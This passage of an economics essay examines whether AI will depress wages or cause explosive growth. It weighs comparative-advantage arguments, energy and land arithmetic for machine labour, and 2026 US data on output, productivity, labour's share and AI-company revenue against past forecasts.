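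Smith anticipates the objection that computing will become cheap. He replies that abundant AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI and therefore the value of its best use. His argument holds only if the supply of computing cannot keep up with demand. He suspects it cannot, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that chipmaking has bottlenecks of its own. But a more expensive factory can make each chip cheaper if it makes many more of them, and the steep fall in the cost of AI performance suggests that supply has kept up so far.

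Restrepo finds another mistake in the usual argument, which is that Ricardo's theory doesn't require both trading partners to specialise. When one partner is very large, it produces both goods and its costs set the price of each. An economy with vast amounts of computing would be the large partner, so people would earn at most the value of the computing their work saves. In Restrepo's model, average wages stay above their pre-AI level, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. His result is milder than Barnett's because his model has no fixed supply of land or energy whose price could rise.

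Smith made his claim conditional from the start. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that his argument holds only if something limits AI without limiting people. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet most of them disappeared when motor vehicles offered a more profitable use for the land and human care that horses needed. People and AI both need energy, so demand from AI could raise energy prices until people could not afford food. In the repost, Smith suggested laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. His conclusion could hold with such laws, but the laws would then be what protects wages, and comparative advantage would only determine which jobs people do.

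### A machine that runs on 20 watts

Suppose a machine can do a person's job on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. At the energy-efficiency ceiling for present chip types, 20 watts could support about 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is within the range of estimates for the brain. Over a full-time work year of 2,000 hours, the machine would use 40 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs $4 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

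The hardware costs more than the energy. If the machine costs $1,000, lasts five years and has to earn 6% interest, it costs $260 a year. It can work all 8,760 hours, so 2,000 hours of its time cost $59. Energy brings the total to about $63, and nobody will pay a person more than that for the same year's work. If bare survival costs $2 a day, a person needs $730 a year to survive.

Trade can still benefit both sides at this wage, even though nobody could live on it. Someone who already has enough to live on could do the job for $60, and the employer would save $3.

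A shortage of energy raises the wage but makes the worker worse off. If electricity costs $10 per kilowatt-hour, the machine becomes more expensive and the maximum wage rises to about $460 a year. A human body uses about 100 watts, or 876 kilowatt-hours a year, so even if someone could turn electricity into food without loss, a year's food would cost $8,760. When other costs are negligible, a year's wage buys 40 of those 876 kilowatt-hours, less than 5%, whatever the price of electricity.

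People could earn their food only in jobs where a machine draws more than 438 watts. A robot doing heavy physical work might use that much. A machine doing only mental work probably would not, because even the highest estimate of the brain's computation would require only about 213 watts at the chip ceiling. Near the limits, physical work would therefore protect people better than office work.

Farming makes the comparison much worse for people. Suppose sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, crops turn 0.1% of it into food, and solar panels turn 20% into electricity. Feeding one person takes 500 square metres. Powering a machine for the hours one person works takes about a tenth of a square metre. If land were the only scarce resource, a worker's wage would only cover the rent on that tenth of a square metre.

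### If people own the scarce resources, and if they lose them

A person who owns land would be far better off than one who lives on wages. If 8 billion people owned equal shares of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, each would have about 5.5 million watts. Growing one person's food on ordinary fields would take about 2% of that, and the owner could rent out the rest. The whole share would be worth about 240,000 times the wage. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is optimistic for this reason, arguing that wages would collapse but investment income would make most people much better off. The arithmetic is sound for people who own something, but those who live on wages alone would benefit only if someone gave them a share.

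Investment may also stop depending on workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers help to fund automation, because some of the money invested comes from their wages. If automation cuts wages too quickly, it can eliminate part of its own funding. "Breakaway" is the point at which the owners of machines and AI save enough to fund further automation without workers' savings.

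Suppose these owners save 30% of their income, and continued automation requires investment worth 20% of output. Breakaway then occurs when they receive two thirds of all income. If ordinary capital already receives one third, AI has to earn half of what used to go to labour. People could still be earning a third of all income at that point, so investors may still need workers' labour long after they stop needing workers' savings.

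In this model, with capital's share at one third, adding more artificial workers raises total human labour income if the elasticity of substitution between artificial and human workers is below 3, and lowers it if the elasticity is above 3. Trammell and Korinek's threshold is higher, at 20, because in their model ordinary capital grows along with the machines.

Jobs can also survive after machines take over most of their tasks. Suppose each job has ten core tasks, and an employer can remove the person only when machines do all ten. If machines do 90% of tasks, spread at random, 65% of jobs still need a person, but at 99% fewer than 10% do. Edhan and Hellman show that pay in the surviving jobs can hold steady or even rise while total labour income shrinks, so average wages could look healthy until quite late in the process.

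Markets can deprive people of scarce local resources, without any theft, by moving those resources to richer buyers elsewhere. Smith gives two examples, the Colorado River, where farm companies use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short, and the Indian famines of the late 1800s, which growing cash crops probably made worse. Near physical limits, machine owners could outbid anyone who needed to rent land for food, because the 500 square metres that feed one person could power machines that do the work of about 4,400 people. Smith expects governments to prevent mass starvation by taxing the owners of AI or limiting AI's energy use.

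Those 500 square metres also make it less safe to assume that people trade voluntarily. A machine owner would gain one worker by hiring the person, but thousands by taking the land. Hanson's formula would give the same growth in both cases, because it includes land but not who owns it. By then, people could no longer defend their land by threatening to stop work.

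## What do the data up to late 2026 show?

AI capabilities have grown quickly for two years, while the economy has grown at close to its usual pace. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record. That gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate, and it put the best models above the trend. American output grew by about 2.3% over roughly the same year.

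These figures are hard to compare, because a point on the index has no natural size. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 1% gain in software efficiency adds 0.065 points, so 14 points corresponds roughly to software becoming 8.5 times as efficient. Growth in the length of tasks that models can complete is similar. By METR's measure, it has doubled every 131 days, or grown about sevenfold a year. But METR requires a model to succeed only half the time, and an employer using a model with that success rate would still have to check every answer.

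Growth models require data on which tasks employers have actually handed over to AI, and at what cost. They don't use either number directly. Computing power grew by about 40% a year for half a century, according to figures in Conversable Economist, without speeding up economic growth.

### An investment boom in the output figures

American output grew by 1.1% in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Explosive growth of 30% a year would require 6.8% a quarter.

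One strong quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Growth was 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, then 2.5% and 2.2% in the first two quarters of 2026, which brings growth over the four quarters to 2.3%. The estimates also change a lot after publication. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* page (2026) shows that the bureau first put second-quarter growth at 1.5% and third-quarter growth at 3.4%. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports a running estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter.

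AI contributed to the strong quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the AI build-out. But building a data centre adds to output before the centre automates any work. So the investment figures show that investors expect AI to earn money, which both gradual and explosive models predict.

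Much of the equipment also comes from abroad, so the boom's direct effect on American output is smaller than the boom itself. If a company spends $100 million on servers and imports $80 million worth of them, investment rises by $100 million, but output rises by only $20 million because imports are subtracted. In the third quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 16.1%, while trade took 3.2 percentage points off growth, according to the Chinese financial news report *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026). The report links the two through chips and servers made in Asia.

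Software prices pose a different measurement problem. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that the revision to investment came largely from new price data for software. If companies spend the same amount on software as before and statisticians decide that its price fell by 5%, measured real investment rises by about 5%, even though nobody bought anything more. When AI is making software cheaper and better at an unknown rate, part of measured growth depends on how statisticians estimate that rate, and their estimate could easily be too low.

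### Output per hour

Productivity should be a better test than output, since replacing people means producing the same amount with fewer hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The revised release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), raises the figure to 2.4%, with output up 2.6% and hours up only 0.2%.

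Productivity growth of 2.4% is 0.9 points above the 2007 to 2019 average of 1.5% a year, but only 0.2 points above the average since 1947. So even if AI caused all of the excess, it added between 0.2 and 0.9 points to productivity growth in a year when the length of task AI could do rose sevenfold. AI may also have offset a slowdown, but no productivity series can show whether it did.

The same release contains the figure that best supports an acceleration, a 5.0% rise over the year in output per hour at nonfinancial corporations. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1%. We would expect a gap like this if AI were speeding up office work but not factory work, but a single year of data for one group of companies could easily be noise.

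Single-quarter figures are even less reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest growth since 2020. But in March 2026 it had put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%. It must have since revised that figure down, or 4.9% would not be the highest since 2020.

### Why has labour's share fallen?

If machines replace people and the owners of the machines collect the income, labour's share of income should fall, and it has. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, as Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports from Commerce Department figures. This puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*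 (2026) gives the annual figures before that:

| Year | Employees' share of income | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 53.0% | |
| 2022 | 51.7% | −1.3 |
| 2023 | 51.5% | −0.2 |
| 2024 | 51.4% | −0.1 |
| 2025 | 50.9% | −0.5 |
| 2026, third quarter | 49.6% | −1.3 |

The share has fallen faster since 2024, as one would expect if AI were responsible. But it fell just as much in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the last weeks of that year, so something other than AI can clearly cause a fall this large.

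The recent fall in labour's share has several possible explanations. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, econjared calculates the percentage change in the share as roughly pay growth minus inflation minus productivity growth. Over the latest year hourly pay rose by 4.2%, consumer prices by about 3.5% and productivity by 2.4%, so the share should have fallen by about 1.7%, or 0.9 of a percentage point. With the same pay rises and inflation of 2%, it would hardly have changed. A good part of the recent fall may therefore be due to inflation that employers have not yet matched with higher pay.

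Tax law also affects the measured labour share. Many American firms have changed their legal form so that their owners receive profits instead of salaries. A doctor who owns part of her practice, for example, may do the same work as before but no longer have her income counted as labour income. econjared cites an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that such relabelling explains about a third of the decline in the corporate labour share since 2000.

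*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the New York Fed, finds that the fall in labour's share of income after the pandemic resembles those after earlier recessions, and that it happened within industries rather than from a shift towards industries that employ few people. These findings are a good reason to doubt that anything new was happening up to 2024, when the paper's industry data end. They are weaker evidence about AI's effect since then, because software that replaced office workers everywhere would also lower labour's share within each industry.

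S&P Global (2026) disagrees and names AI as a leading contributor since the pandemic. It quotes an economist who points out that companies are investing heavily in data centres and that the returns go mainly to shareholders. That could well be true without any substitution. In Korinek and colleagues' scenario model, scarce capital earns extra income during a build-out, and workers catch up later, once capital is more plentiful.

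In Hanson's example, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years, and people's share of pay shrinks to a third of what it was. Starting from 51%, labour would lose about 8.5 points a year. American employees have lost 1.3 points since 2025, so even if AI caused the whole fall, substitution is running at less than a sixth of the speed in Hanson's example.

### When would Anthropic's revenue equal world output?

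AI revenue is where the growth-rate argument looks strongest. Fortune's account of Anthropic's securities filing (November 2026) puts the company's revenue at $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Growth was about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, or $30 trillion a quarter, which is about 1,800 times Anthropic's revenue. If output stays constant and revenue keeps growing at a rate r per quarter, the two are equal after

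quarters = ln(1,765) / ln(1 + r)

| What continues | Revenue equals world output in |
|---|---|
| Second-quarter growth (144% a quarter) | September 2028 |
| Growth over the whole year (12-fold a year) | August 2029 |
| Third-quarter growth (47% a quarter) | June 2031 |
| The slowdown (growth falls by two thirds every quarter) | never; revenue levels off at $21 billion a quarter |

All four rows use the same company's figures from the same twelve months. The first three are absurd, since people would have to spend their entire income on one supplier. The last is not a sensible forecast either, because it extends a slowdown that has been observed only once. But it shows that the growth rate alone is a poor guide to the date, since a single quarter's change in the rate moves the date from two years away to never.

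Revenue also differs from output, because national accounts count only the value each firm adds. The money Anthropic pays for computing becomes revenue for cloud companies and chipmakers. In the third quarter, Anthropic's operating expenses exceeded its revenue by $567 million.

OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, according to Fortune (December 2026). The two companies count sales through partners differently, but their combined revenue is about $120 billion a year, or 0.1% of world output. Even if they doubled that revenue in a year and all of the increase were new output, world growth would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point.

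### Old forecasts that have come due

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching acceleration in growth. He reasoned that rapid progress in computing could make growth explode in either of two ways. Buyers might spend a growing share of their money on information goods until those goods dominated demand, or information capital might replace labour so easily that capital's share of income rose and productivity growth accelerated.

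Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Productivity growth, for example, had not accelerated. Capital's share of income had risen, as an approaching singularity would require, but he estimated that at recent trends the variables moving in the right direction would take about a century to reach the necessary level.

Newer data change his result only a little. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, faster than in the 2010s but about the same as the average since 1947, so the productivity test still fails. The income test passes more clearly than it did. Labour's share in nonfarm businesses, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 53.7% in early 2026 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). It has since fallen to 52.7%. Labour's share would reach zero in about 125 years at the average pace since 2000, or in 26 years at the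 pace of the last two quarters. But two quarters of data are too few to support a 26-year projection, just as they were too few for the Anthropic projection.

Hanson's median date for a new growth mode, about 2025, has also passed. He projected that the new mode would double world output within weeks, or a few years at most, whereas at today's growth of around 3% a year doubling takes more than 20 years. Because the date was a median, his forecast gave even odds that the change would come later, so passing the date does not refute it. Heinz von Foerster's forecast of an infinite human population on 13 November 2026 failed more clearly, since about 8 billion people were alive on that date.

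The most recent test is of Epoch AI's GATE model. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 in the model's default run, a result they call extremely unlikely. In the same run, the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, almost a quarter of world output, when the largest announced project was $500 billion over several years. After they added uncertainty about how far automation can go and let AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, optimal investment was still about 15% of world output.

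Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they allow that investors may see something the model leaves out. The second explanation seems more likely to account for most of the 50-fold gap. GATE leaves out the time it takes to develop robots and the slow spread of technology through companies, both of which would make investors wait. Still, Potlogea and Ho's main result doesn't depend on the 2025 figure. With all the model's optional frictions switched on, including displaced workers who cannot change tasks, output grows by 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks. Ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't refute that unless AI can already do 40% of tasks.

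### What would tell the models apart?

In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) collects forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade, which range from 0.1% to 30%. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to make American productivity 0.71% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, or about 0.07% a year. In a scenario of Anton Korinek's, output grows by 18% a year, about 250 times Acemoglu's annual figure, and is more than five times as large after ten years. Shenk calls the difference 25-fold, but that compares Korinek's annual rate with Acemoglu's ten-year total.

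Output figures will distinguish some of these forecasts much sooner than others. Quarterly growth since the start of 2025 has typically differed from its average by about 1.8 points. If the trend without AI were known and each quarter were independent, an added effect would stand out from that noise after roughly

quarters = (2 × 1.8 / added growth)²

| Forecast | Added growth per year | Time until it stands out |
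|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | over 600 years |
| OECD | 0.5 points | 13 years |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | 18 months |
| Korinek's fast scenario | about 16 points | one quarter |

The times in the table are all too short because they assume the trend is known, which it isn't. But they show why the argument has lasted so long. A year of ordinary growth is decisive evidence that an explosion has not begun, but it is almost no evidence about whether AI is adding half a percentage point to growth or nothing, and it doesn't rule out an explosion starting next year.

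Shenk therefore looks for earlier signs, and traces the differences between the forecasts to three disagreements. One is between Acemoglu and Korinek, over which tasks AI can learn. Acemoglu thinks AI learns well only where success is easy to measure, as in transcribing audio, and will do little for nursing, teaching or hiring. Korinek thinks tasks range continuously from easy to hard, and that AI keeps learning harder ones. Shenk proposes to watch wages: Acemoglu is right if copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and electricians' pay holds up, and Korinek is right if wage gaps between occupations shrink unusually fast.

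This test could easily give the wrong answer. In Korinek and colleagues' own extreme scenario, very fast growth comes with lower wages for cognitive work and much higher wages elsewhere. Rising pay for electricians shows that machines can't yet do their work, but it is consistent with both very slow and very fast growth. Tracking cognitive employment together with total output would be more useful, because only in the fast scenario does output surge while cognitive jobs disappear.

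The second disagreement is about whether companies and regulators can absorb what AI can do. Shenk suggests tracking how widely firms use AI in health care and other regulated sectors, where licensing and liability slow adoption most. In May 2026 he reported, based on Census Bureau data, that AI use was below 10% in most American sectors. If use keeps rising in hospitals as it has in software companies, the institutional weak links are constraining adoption less. If it levels off there while models keep improving, that would support the OECD economists' estimate that AI adds barely half a percentage point to growth.

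The third is whether AI can automate research, which matters most for an explosion. Shenk's proposed signs include more patents per dollar of research spending, higher success rates in clinical trials, and above all research output that grows with computing power instead of the number of researchers. In May he saw no overall upturn in scientific productivity, although he said AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, had accelerated structural biology.

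The rate at which open problems in mathematics are solved has since risen sharply. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. This is strong evidence against the view that AI can only assist researchers. It is weaker evidence about economic growth, because a computer can check a proof and mathematicians don't need laboratories, patients or regulatory approval. Drug development needs all three, so a rise in trial success rates or a fall in development times would be much stronger evidence that faster discovery is reaching the rest of the economy.
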